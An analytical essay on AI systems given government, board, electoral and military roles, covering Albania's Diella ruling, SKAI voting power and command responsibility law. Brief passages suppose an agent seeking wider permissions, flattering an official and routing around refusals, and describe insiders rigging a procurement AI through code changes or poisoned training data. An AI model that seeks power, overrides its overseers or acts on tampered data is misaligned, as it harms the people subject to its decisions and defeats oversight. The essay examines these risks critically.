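# Artificial minds in government and military command: office, influence, legitimacy and representation

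## What it means to hold power, to seek it and to be represented

Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer citizens' questions, check applications and recommend decisions, and armed forces use it to analyse information for commanders. A few people have presented an AI system as a candidate or as a member of a government. The earliest attempt was probably a Russian campaign in 2017, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. People debating such systems often treat them as artificial minds, meaning possible agents with aims or interests of their own, without necessarily thinking that they are conscious. They disagree about whether these systems hold power, whether the systems want it, and whether humans owe them a say, and treating these questions as one causes a good deal of confusion.

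The best-known case is Albania's Diella, which was a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his new cabinet. Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. The newspaper Dawn reported Rama's promise that it would take all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts. *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* (JavaNews) reproduced a text from the government's website that gave Diella the title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (DW, 2025) called it "officially a Cabinet minister".

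Yet President Bajram Begaj never appointed Diella. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* notes that Diella was not among the sixteen ministers he appointed on 15 September. Begaj instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports that when journalists asked about the legal basis, Begaj's office replied that the prime minister met the constitution's conditions for the post. The office did not claim that the software met them. Thirty-nine opposition deputies challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court and lost, partly because the judges found that Diella was not a minister whose appointment they could review. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) summarises the reasons the judges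 published in November 2026, which describe Diella as a platform without legal personality and outside the Council of Ministers.

For the title to be literally true, a law would have to create the post and give it powers, and someone with the right to appoint would have to appoint the system. The system would have to be eligible for the post, and parliament and the courts would need a way to hold it to account and remove it. According to the court's findings, the Albanian decrees met none of these requirements.

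Journalists also use "AI minister" for a human politician in charge of AI policy. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* is about Kanishka Narayan, a British politician to whom the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a seat in cabinet. A machine serving as minister could hold any portfolio (Rama wanted his for procurement). To tell which meaning is intended, a reader can ask who would have to explain a failure to parliament. In Britain it would be the minister, Narayan, but in Albania it would be Rama, because the software cannot be held to account.

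### Powers, persons and interests

Diella runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, as do most of the systems in this debate. A language model alone can only respond with text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a tender database or a payment system, that let it act. A chatbot that explains the tender rules can mislead a bidder, but an agent with access to the register of contracts could record an award there, whether or not any law allowed it. In October 2025 Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system".

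An office is a position with legally defined powers and duties that exists independently of whoever fills it. One example is Albania's Prosecutor General, as described in the text of the constitution published by the Constitute Project. Parliament chooses the holder by a three-fifths majority from three candidates, all lawyers with at least fifteen years' experience, for a single seven-year term. The constitution lists the office's powers and the ways the term can end, including resignation, retirement age, incapacity, and dismissal by the Constitutional Court for grave misconduct or a criminal conviction. The drafters plainly had a human holder in mind. It is hard to know what would count as a program resigning, or which of several running copies would hold the post. Some offices also carry a share of military command, which is the legal authority to direct subordinates together with responsibility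 for what they do. Albania's president, for example, commands the armed forces in peacetime through the prime minister and the defence minister.

Whoever holds an office has formal authority, the legal right to make binding decisions or give binding orders. De facto influence is the actual effect on decisions, with or without a legal right. A trusted aide may shape many laws that a ceremonial head of state only signs. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full the announcement in which the Albanian judges held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The judges were concerned with formal authority, which a court can settle by a ruling, but a court has no comparable way to stop officials from doing whatever the software suggests.

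Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it as well as human beings, so the lack of a body does not settle whether an artificial mind can have it. In September 2025, the avatar told parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). The underlying argument is that whatever can perform a minister's duties should qualify as a minister. According to 24 Ore, two judges who dissented from the ruling held that a minister must be a natural person, because someone has to bear political and legal responsibility for the decisions.

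The majority did not have to choose between these positions, but it noted that Diella has no organisation, no property of its own and no independent liability, according to the passage quoted in the news report *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). A court can make a company pay because the company owns property. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that when the actor Anila Bisha objected to the use of her face and voice for the avatar, she sued the cabinet, a state company, the national information agency and Rama himself. There was no point in suing Diella, which had neither property nor liability of its own. Parliament could in principle let a program own property and bear liability, as it does for companies, but that alone would not allow the program to become a minister, since no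 company can be one either.

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Most people would grant moral status to a dog but not to a company, although the law in most countries treats the company as a person and the dog as property. Political representation gives someone's interests or views a voice in binding collective decisions. Voting for a deputy is the familiar form, but a guardian or a public advocate can represent people who do not vote.

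"Legitimate" has two senses. Power has normative legitimacy when someone holds and exercises it rightfully, though philosophers disagree about what makes it rightful. It has perceived legitimacy when the people subject to it believe it is rightful. Surveys can measure this belief but cannot show that it is correct. With AI, the two kinds of legitimacy could differ widely. Citizens who are tired of paying bribes might well trust an avatar more than an official, and Rama's talk of incorruptible tenders appealed to that weariness. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, complained to DW that Albanians were hearing that they no longer needed to control the government through parliament, because "pure intelligence can do it all". If he is right, people could come to trust the machine more even as they lose ways to check it.

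### Five positions an AI can occupy

An AI system can play several roles in a public decision, and the same software can move from one role to another without any change in its code. Suppose a roads agency buys a program to help process bids for its contracts. As a tool, the program adds up prices and flags missing certificates when an official tells it to. The official decides and answers for the result, and the agency can drop the program as it would a spreadsheet. The Albanian court treated Diella as this kind of tool, calling it an instrument for processing procurement data and leaving responsibility with the official or body that holds the legal power. It also required that the authorities be able to suspend such a system if there is a risk of tampering with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

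Once the program recommends a winner, it becomes an adviser. Formally, very little changes, since the official still signs the decision and is accountable for it, and the agency can still end its contract with the supplier. But an official with forty files to review in one afternoon may sign every recommendation, and after some years the agency may employ nobody who could rank the bids without the program. Removing it would then be legally simple but very awkward in practice. Software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human who formally decides is called a decision-support system.

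If the agency lets the program award every contract below a certain sum without a signature, the program holds delegated powers. It decides individual cases within limits that humans wrote, while the agency answers for the awards and can withdraw the delegation. Rama promised something close to this for tenders, though a month later DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. Whether the law permits this arrangement varies by country. If a tool cannot receive public powers, as the Albanian court holds, an automatic award presumably counts in law as the agency's act, and a losing bidder would sue the agency.

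An office-holder's powers come with the post, not from a superior. An AI in that position would decide in its own right and would itself have to answer to parliament, the courts or the voters. Only the procedure laid down by law could remove it. That last condition is hard to meet, because somebody always runs the servers. Albania's information agency built Diella on language models from OpenAI, which Microsoft supplies through its cloud service. Either the agency or a supplier could presumably switch such a minister off without asking parliament. They could also change its behaviour with an update, which would be more like replacing the minister. An AI could hold an office in the full sense only if the law also bound the people who maintain it.

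A represented constituent is a being whose interests or views others must take into account when they make decisions, but it makes none of those decisions itself. Legislators or officials decide and answer to the public for what they decide. If the AI had a representative, the representative would answer for whether it had spoken faithfully on the AI's behalf. Because a constituent has no post to lose, removal would mean that the authorities ended its representation or that someone shut the system down. A shutdown is one of the decisions on which its representative would most want to speak.

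### Power, wanting and a claim to a say

Each of the three disputes from the beginning can end in a yes while the other two end in a no. To start with power, suppose a procurement program about as complicated as a thermostat discards every bid without a valid licence and awards the contract to the cheapest of the rest. If the agency treats the result as final, companies gain and lose millions by it, so the program holds power in any ordinary sense of the word. But the program wants nothing, and nobody owes it a hearing. If the rule were changed so that the most expensive bid won, it would apply the new rule just as regularly.

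An AI agent could also want power without having any. Developers might train an agent to close as many cases as possible, and it might then request wider permissions, flatter the official who grants them, and try another route when she refuses. If it kept this up as circumstances changed, it would be fair to say that it wanted influence, in the thin sense that it reliably acted to gain it, whether or not it felt anything. If every attempt failed, it would have no power, and if it had no welfare, nobody would wrong it by ignoring its requests.

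An AI could also have interests but no ambition. Small children are in roughly this situation. The law protects them and adults speak for them, but nobody thinks they should hold public office. An AI that could suffer might have a claim to a voice in decisions about its treatment without being fit to govern. Running a ministry well would not by itself give a program such a claim.

The three questions also call for different evidence. Finding out whether a system holds power requires reading the law and tracing who actually changes what. Finding out whether it wants power requires observing how it behaves when the incentives and obstacles vary. Whether it has a claim to a say depends on whether it has interests, which is partly a question about its inner workings and partly one for moral philosophy. Diella's speech to parliament is poor evidence on all three. Rama gave the avatar some of his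 own speaking time, so it had no right to speak there. The headline of Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* includes the line "They have called me unconstitutional, this has hurt me", but Dawn reported that it was unclear how the video was generated or where the speech came from. A speechwriter could have written the sentence, or a language model could have produced it after learning from human writing how people who feel insulted express themselves.

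## AI systems given seats in cabinets, boards and elections

Since 2017 several governments, a sovereign wealth fund and a number of campaigners have announced that an AI system would take a seat that a person normally fills. The arrangements behind these similar-sounding announcements differ a good deal. A useful comparison starts with the legal instrument, if there is one, and then covers what powers it gave the system, who signs the resulting decisions, who is liable for them, and who can switch the system off.

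### What the Albanian decrees gave Diella

Diella's title rests on two presidential decrees, one of 12 September 2025 appointing Rama prime minister and one of 15 September appointing his cabinet. Diella appears only in Rama's entry in the English list of ministers on the Albanian Government website, as a "virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence Diella" for which the prime minister "assumes responsibility". The new ministers took their oath with a hand on the constitution. One of them, Adea Pirdeni, became minister for public administration and anti-corruption, a portfolio that overlaps heavily with the work Rama wanted Diella to do.

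This wording gave Rama a responsibility but gave nothing to the software. The Constitutional Court read the decrees similarly and, according to 24 Ore, found that they provided no sufficient legal basis for new powers, duties or state structures. Rama could presumably have commissioned the software without a decree, since the state's information agency had launched it as a chatbot eight months earlier.

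The opposition deputies argued that the president had invented a ministerial post and given the prime minister a task that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. The court rejected their case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on that argument. According to the announcement printed by Epoka e Re, the judges considered three possible grounds for jurisdiction. The court can review general rules made by state bodies, but these provisions concerned only the prime minister, Rama. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but a fifth of the deputies could not bring one here because nobody had taken a power away from them. It can also check whether the holder of a constitutional office was eligible for it, but the judges saw no such office-holder here, whatever terms the decrees used.

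Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to serve as deputies, and only citizens aged eighteen or over are eligible, so a program plainly does not qualify. But *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* quotes the Constitutional Court's reasoning that the rules on eligibility, conflicts of office and verification did not apply to the "virtual minister" because it was a program and not a natural person. A future government could therefore call any program a minister, and opponents would have trouble getting the court to consider the matter as long as the decree made a human being responsible for the program.

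The two dissenting judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, wanted the court to rule on the merits. They argued that presenting a program as a minister conflicts with the laws on how the cabinet and the state administration are organised, so the title was not only a matter of image or political taste. The majority was probably right that Diella had acquired no powers. But the dissenters had noticed a different harm, that citizens dealing with a "minister" may reasonably assume the title has legal backing.

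One judge agreed with the result but objected to how the majority reached it. Radio Nacional reports that he thought it was enough to find that the provisions were not general rules, and that the majority should not have gone on to questions the deputies had never raised. He worried that, because a court will not normally rehear what it has already decided, a ruling on points nobody argued might prevent a later applicant from arguing them.

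The proceedings were also slow. The judges considered the case from written documents in May 2026 and ruled on 8 October, almost thirteen months after the decrees. The decrees remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026).

The court declined to examine the substance of the case but still set conditions for any use of AI in public administration. Such use needs a clear and foreseeable basis in law, especially where the output can affect people's rights or duties. Institutions must provide human oversight, protect personal data and the system's security, and guard against discrimination and biased results. Officials remain responsible and may not use the technology as an excuse. It is uncertain how firmly these conditions bind anyone, because the court did not rule on the merits, but they do establish who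 signs and who is liable. Rama's responsibility for Diella's "functioning" presumably includes the right to switch it off.

### Diella's work and the agency behind it

By November 2026 Diella was a busy help desk. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a video message made for the launch of a new procurement system. According to the script, the avatar had handled more than three million interactions since 12 January 2025 and helped issue over 160,000 documents with an electronic seal. In version 4.0, then seventeen days old, citizens can describe what they need in ordinary language, and the software opens the right service and helps with the steps needed to get the document. The script gives traffic as 20,000 interactions a day. If the three million total is right, the average since January 2025 was about 4,500 a day.

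These are the government's own figures, and an interaction might be anything from a mistyped question to a completed application. Software that opens services and carries out steps is still closer to an AI agent than to the "chatbot" that critics described in 2025. But it takes those steps on behalf of the citizen who asked, not on behalf of the state to award a contract.

Rama's ambitions for Diella in procurement have shrunk since his first promise. The November 2026 script gives Diella only the task of contributing to public procurement reform. *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a plan in which a central purchasing operator will buy for state institutions, with money from the following year's budget. AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, but nothing in the plan as described lets it choose the winning bid. Companies will no longer have to collect certificates for each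 bid, because Diella will manage a virtual file on every business.

Keeping the files still carries influence. Suppose that a construction company pays its overdue taxes but the file still shows it as a debtor. If the operator excludes debtors automatically, the company drops out before any official has compared the bids, even though no law would have given Diella the power to exclude anyone. The company may not learn why it was excluded. Its remedy would depend on factors such as whether it can see its own file, who must correct an error, and whether the tender waits in the meantime. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted in August that the government promised auditable decisions but had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

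Parliament has had little opportunity to ask questions. When Rama presented the avatar there in September 2025, opposition deputies protested against a minister that could not be questioned, banging their fists on the desks and shouting over him. The speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. The Socialist majority then approved the new government's programme without the usual exchange with the opposition, so nobody questioned the human ministers that day either.

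Prosecutors are investigating the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella and works under the prime minister's authority. Tirana Times reported that the authorities had put its director, its deputy director and three businessmen under house arrest. It said this was the first time Albanian prosecutors had treated public procurement as an organised crime operation. According to IntelliNews, which drew on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of property, vehicles and money worth more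 than €40 million.

As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted anyone, so these remain accusations. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The accusations concern the people who maintained the software, and nothing in the case suggests that anyone tampered with the software itself.

It does bear on Rama's main argument for an artificial minister, which is that a program cannot take a bribe. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch had attacked that argument two weeks after the announcement, before the arrests entered the discussion. He argued that ordinary collusion over a tender is risky because officials and companies have to conspire, and any of them may talk. But if a program that outsiders cannot inspect picks the winner, someone with access could change its code or plant misleading examples in its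 training data, and the favoured company would win without leaving a trail.

Kayser-Bril's argument depends on the program being closed to inspection. Software can leave better evidence than a meeting in a restaurant if it records every input, output and change to its instructions, and someone outside the agency holds a copy. An auditor could then run last year's bids through last year's version and see whether the same company wins. This would be harder with Diella than with a simple scoring program, since last year's language model may no longer be available. Kayser-Bril was also writing when Rama still promised that the software would decide tenders. Under the November 2026 plan, anyone cheating through Diella would have to do it in the company files or the risk analysis, which are less conspicuous than the award itself.

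### Advisers at the cabinet table

The United Arab Emirates gave its system a more cautious title, "advisory member" of the cabinet. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would take up that role from January 2026. It would also sit on the Ministerial Development Council, which prepares cabinet business, and on the boards of federal bodies and government companies. Its tasks are to analyse decisions as members discuss them and to give technical advice.

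The system's advisory status is enough to answer most of the test. The constitution of the Emirates requires ministers to be citizens, and the cabinet decides by a majority of its members, so the system holds no vote and human ministers remain responsible for each resolution. The government that installed the system can remove it. Its contribution since January 2026 is much harder to establish, because the constitution makes cabinet deliberations secret. If a minister dropped a plan after reading the system's analysis, outsiders would not know why the plan never appeared.

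The number of bodies an AI system advises may matter more than its rank in any of them. A human adviser sits on a few boards at most, and advisers on different boards make different mistakes. One system that advises every board could repeat the same error everywhere, for example by underestimating how much a new regulation costs small companies. The cabinet would normally be the place to catch a federal board's mistake, but it would be consulting the same system and could take its agreement with the board as confirmation.

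Romania had tried something smaller in March 2023, when its government introduced Ion as an AI councillor to the prime minister. Ion was supposed to collect and summarise what Romanians wanted, not make decisions. AlgorithmWatch recounts that the prime minister demonstrated it in a live "dialogue" that later turned out to be staged, and that its website stopped responding in early 2025. The title of councillor carried no legal powers, so no resignation or dismissal was needed.

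### SKAI and the value of one vote

Samruk-Kazyna, the fund through which Kazakhstan owns many of its largest companies, claimed more than the Emirates did. In October 2025 it announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with voting rights. A listing document published in Hong Kong in 2026 describes SKAI only as an additional member on a pilot basis.

"Additional" may mean that SKAI is a board member whose vote counts with the others, or that it sits beside the lawful members and states a view that the minutes record. The second reading is more likely. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons on a board of directors, so unless a special rule for the fund overrides it, a resolution that passed because of SKAI's vote would be open to challenge. A company's lawyers would have good reason to let such a system vote only where its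 vote would not change the outcome. Investors also rely on listing documents more than on press releases, which is a reason to give the listing documents' more cautious wording more weight.

A consultative vote is never decisive, but a counted vote can be. On a board of eight that decides by simple majority, a motion needs five votes, so one member's vote changes the result only if exactly four of the other seven vote yes. If those seven each vote yes or no at random with equal probability, this happens in 35 of the 128 possible combinations, or 27% of the time.

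Scholars of voting call this the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, after the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and the lawyer John Banzhaf. The result depends on the board's rules. If the chairman's side wins a tie, for example, the eighth member's share falls to 30 cases in 128, or 23%. The measure also simplifies by treating each director's vote as a coin toss. In practice, most boards agree on most things before they vote, and then no single vote changes the outcome.

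The measure also doesn't show who controls the vote. People choose the documents SKAI sees, the instructions it works under and the wording of the question, and its answer to a proposal will depend on all three. Suppose one director's staff look after the system and, by design or by habit, it always agrees with him. The other six directors can vote in 64 ways. On a board of seven humans, his vote would have been decisive in 20 of those cases, or 31%. With SKAI's counted vote added to his own, he controls two of eight votes, which are decisive whenever three or four of the other directors vote yes. That happens in 35 of the 64 cases, or 55%. In this example, the other directors keep their votes but each lose some influence, and SKAI itself gains no power.

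A consultative seat also carries risks. If one human director on the board of seven always followed SKAI's recommendation, the system would in effect cast that director's vote and be decisive in 31% of cases, slightly more often than with a counted vote of its own on a board of eight. The director, though, would still sign the minutes, could be sued for neglecting her duties, and could change her mind about following SKAI.

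Liability is the weakest part of any plan to give an AI system a vote on a board. Directors generally owe the company care and loyalty, and may have to pay for losses they cause by breaching those duties. SKAI, like Diella, has no assets. If it cast the deciding vote for a disastrous investment, the fund would have to seek compensation from the directors who voted the same way or from whoever ran the system, and each could blame the others. The fund could reduce the problem by making a named director responsible for SKAI's vote, much as the Albanian decrees made Rama responsible for Diella, but that director might then reasonably ask to cast the vote himself.

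### AI candidates in elections

Unlike an appointment, an election requires the authorities to check in advance who may stand, so supporters of AI candidates have either stayed off the ballot or put forward a human being.

| Campaign | Office sought | Legal candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa | President of Russia, 2018 | None | Never on the ballot |
| SAM | Seat in New Zealand's parliament, 2020 | None | Never on the ballot |
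| Michihito Matsuda's AI campaign | Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | Matsuda | About 4,000 votes, third place |
| Synthetic Party | Seats in Denmark's parliament, 2022 | None on the party's behalf | Party did not qualify |
| Andrew Gray's "AI-powered" campaign | Seat in Britain's parliament, 2023 | Gray | 99 of about 36,000 votes |
| AI Steve | Seat in Britain's parliament, 2024 | Steve Endacott | 179 votes |
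| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller | 327 of about 11,500 votes |

The campaigns that never reached a ballot were hardly attempts at office. Alisa was a voice assistant made by the Russian technology company Yandex. Evgeny Rodionov, a YouTuber, organised a petition for it and a website on which it was "running for president", but AlgorithmWatch found no indication that he tried to submit the candidacy. SAM was a chatbot whose makers in New Zealand did not rule out having it run one day. The project stopped posting on social media in March 2018, two years before the next general election. The Synthetic Party, which a Danish artists' collective built around a chatbot called Leader Lars, wanted to stand in a national election but did not gather the roughly 20,000 declarations of support that Denmark then required of a new party.

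The candidates who reached the ballot used the technology in different ways. Matsuda told voters in Tama, a city in western Tokyo, that AI would analyse the city's business and free it from favouritism. Gray, a lawyer, planned to take his positions from people rather than a machine, using Polis, a program that collects short statements from many participants and shows where groups agree. Endacott, a businessman, offered the voters of Brighton an avatar that would talk to them at any hour and gather their policy ideas. Miller promised to let his chatbot make the mayor's decisions. He also claimed to be the first person to put AI directly on a ballot, a claim AlgorithmWatch calls false.

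Of these cases, only Miller's plan would have brought a machine close to exercising an office. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, argued that the law allows only a qualified elector, meaning a person entitled to vote, to run for office, and that a chatbot is not one. Local officials kept Miller on the ballot because he was a qualified elector himself. Both positions can be right, because a vote for VIC was legally a vote for Miller, who could have ignored the chatbot once in office.

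The eligibility rules in these countries do not mention machines. They exclude them by asking for things that a program lacks:

- Russia requires its president to be a citizen of at least 35 who has lived in the country for a set number of years.
- New Zealand requires candidates for parliament to be citizens and registered voters.
- Japan requires mayors to be Japanese nationals aged 25 or over.
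- Denmark ties the right to stand for parliament to the right to vote in its elections, which depends on citizenship, residence and age.
- Britain admits British, Irish and certain Commonwealth citizens from the age of 18.
- Wyoming requires candidates for mayor to be qualified electors.

Citizenship is the main eligibility requirement that keeps AI systems from standing for office. Age is a weaker barrier, since a program could eventually meet it, and a residence requirement would raise the question of where a program is located. A legislature that wanted to admit an AI candidate would have to make it a citizen or write a separate rule for it. Some American states have instead passed statutes that deny AI systems legal personality.

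The proxy arrangement avoids these rules because it needs no change in the law, but it gives voters little assurance that the member will follow the software. Denmark's constitution binds members of parliament only to their own conscience, not to instructions from voters, so if the Synthetic Party had won a seat, its deputy could have voted against Leader Lars every time. In Britain too, a member of parliament who broke a promise to follow an avatar would ordinarily keep the seat until the next election. A candidate could sign a contract to obey the software, but a court would be unlikely to enforce it against someone in public office.

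The small votes are weak evidence of what people think of AI in politics. Outsiders without an established party usually do badly, and nobody ran the same candidate with and without a chatbot to measure its effect. Miller's 2.8% in Cheyenne was about ten times Gray's share in England, but the results are hard to compare because Miller was running for mayor of a small American city and Gray for a seat in a national parliament.

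OpenAI, a California company, shut down Miller's chatbot, VIC, while he was running for mayor of Cheyenne. He had built it on one of the company's models, and OpenAI's rules restricted the use of its products in political campaigns. Miller stayed on the ballot. If he had won and kept his promise to let VIC make the decisions, OpenAI could have cut off the mayor's decision-maker by closing his account, and the city would have had no say.

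## Whether an AI could hold a military command

A cabinet or company board can give an AI system a seat and leave the legal duties with the people around it. This is harder to do with a military command, because soldiers must obey their commander at the risk of their lives, and a court may punish the commander for what the soldiers do.

### What a commander has that an adviser lacks

Command begins with an appointment. In the United States, the president appoints military officers, and the law requires regular officers to be citizens of good moral character who are physically fit for active service. The appointment carries a right to give binding orders to a particular unit. Subordinates must obey those orders if they are lawful, and a soldier who wilfully refuses may go to prison. The commander answers for the result, including some crimes that subordinates commit. *Artificial Intelligence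 in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) cites NATO and American definitions that are both based on a commander's authority. The American one adds that the commander must be "properly designated".

Suppose an air-defence battery uses a program that tracks incoming missiles. If the program shows the captain which missile to engage first, it is advising her. If it fires the interceptors itself once she switches it on, it is controlling a weapon, as some defensive systems on ships have done for decades. It would be in command only if it could order a sergeant to move a launcher to an exposed ridge, and the sergeant could face a court martial for refusing.

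American law does not currently give a program the power to give binding military orders. The offences of disobedience concern orders from officers and other members of the armed forces, so a service member who ignored a program's instruction would commit an offence only if a human superior had adopted it as an order.

A machine might still have the effect of a commander without holding the rank. In an article for the European Leadership Network, James Johnson calls this the "AI commander" problem and warns that automating military decisions would make AI a de facto strategic actor. In his imagined war over Taiwan, a swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its controllers and engages an American carrier group on its own. The drones would have started a battle between two nuclear powers without commanding anyone.

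### Responsible command in the law of war

The main treaty on this question is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Article 43 defines armed forces as organised forces "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates", and requires them to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Because the article refers to a command rather than a commander, an AI in charge of one battalion would not necessarily breach it, provided that a human brigade commander answered for the battalion. Members of armed forces that meet this definition are normally entitled to fight, and to be treated as prisoners of war if captured. If nobody answered for the battalion, an enemy could argue that its soldiers did not have these rights.

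Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches of the law where they can, report those that occur, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate, and make sure that their subordinates know the law. A program could do much of this. For example, it could test every soldier on the treatment of prisoners and forward a suspicious radio message within seconds. But it could not start proceedings, because national law gives that power to particular officials.

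Article 86 deals with commanders who fail in these duties. A subordinate's crime does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and who did not take all feasible measures against it. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes such a failure a ground for conviction. Under its Article 28, a prosecutor has to prove the following about a military commander, or a person effectively acting as one:

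- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

An AI could satisfy the element of control, since it would have control in fact if soldiers obeyed its orders. Knowledge is less straightforward. A log might prove that the AI had received a report of executions at ten past two, and would be better evidence than most people's memories. But the "should have known" standard compares the accused with a reasonable commander, and judges have no settled idea of what a reasonable program would notice. Blaming the AI for failing to act also assumes that it had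 a duty to act and could fairly be blamed for neglecting it.

An AI commander could not be punished. The court has jurisdiction only over natural persons. Its penalties are imprisonment, fines and the forfeiture of assets that came from the crime, and a program has no liberty or property to lose.

A human superior could supply most of what is missing. If a brigadier had an AI in charge of one of her battalions, the battalion's soldiers would still be her subordinates. If they shot prisoners and she heard of it and did nothing, Article 28 would apply to her as usual. But the AI's knowledge would not automatically count as hers. If the AI received a report of the killings and never passed it on, the prosecutor would have to show that she should have known anyway, perhaps because she had never required it to forward such reports.

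Holding her liable for the AI's own orders is harder. Suppose the AI mistakes a village school for a barracks and orders artillery fire on it, and the gun crew reasonably trusts the coordinates. The crew lacks the intent and knowledge that a war crime generally requires, and the law attributes no intent to the program. Without a crime by her forces, Article 28 gives the court no basis for convicting the brigadier. National law might still punish her for neglecting her duty if she had installed the AI without proper tests, and the state might owe compensation. A human colonel who made the same mistake honestly would not have committed a war crime either, but a court could examine whether his mistake was honest and convict him if he had known children were there.

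### American policy on weapons and the chain of command

The United States has ratified neither treaty, though it accepts command responsibility as part of the law of war. Its best-known policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, January 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but their designers must make sure that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before fielding. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate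 care and follow the law of war.

The directive therefore applies to a drone that picks out a tank, but not to a program that tells a tank crew where to drive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then also cover software that assigns targets to many units, which is much closer to command than a single drone is.

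In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

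The memorandum is more explicit about command than the directive is. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". American courts tend to read "individual" as a human being, as a federal appeals court did in 2022 when it ruled that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent. Read this way, the memorandum excludes AI from the chain. But a later president could rewrite it, and it creates no enforceable rights, so a soldier could not rely on it in court to challenge an order from a machine.

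In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss a policy that makes the chain of command, not an outside regulator, accountable for military AI. Much then depends on whether someone in the chain can fairly be held responsible for what an AI does.

### The argument that nobody would be responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". Three years later Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, made a related case against autonomous weapons in an article called "Killer Robots". Applied to an AI commander, the combined argument runs as follows:

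1. It is wrong to fight in a way that leaves nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it well enough.
3. Developers cannot foresee what a learning system will order in battle, and they may have warned the buyer of this.
4. The officer who puts the system in charge cannot foresee its orders either, since the purpose of the appointment is to let it use its own judgement.
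5. The system is not responsible, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it.
6. An AI command may therefore leave nobody responsible for wrongful deaths, and it is wrong to set one up.

The second and third steps draw mainly on Matthias, and the demand that a person be responsible in war comes from Sparrow. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are not fully answerable for what they do.

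The argument is somewhat weaker when the machine commands people, because the soldiers who carry out its orders are responsible for their own actions. A soldier who shoots prisoners because a program told him to is still guilty of a crime. But many wrongful deaths in war come from errors that the soldiers involved cannot recognise, such as an attack on the wrong building.

The fourth premise, unpredictability, is also not enough to establish a responsibility gap. Generals cannot foresee everything a human colonel will do, and the law deals with this by holding the colonel responsible for his own decisions. Unpredictability leads to a gap only if the fifth premise is also true and the AI that replaces the colonel cannot answer for anything. An AI with interests of its own might mind losing its post, which would weaken the fifth premise, but the ability to suffer from punishment is a poor reason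 to give it a command.

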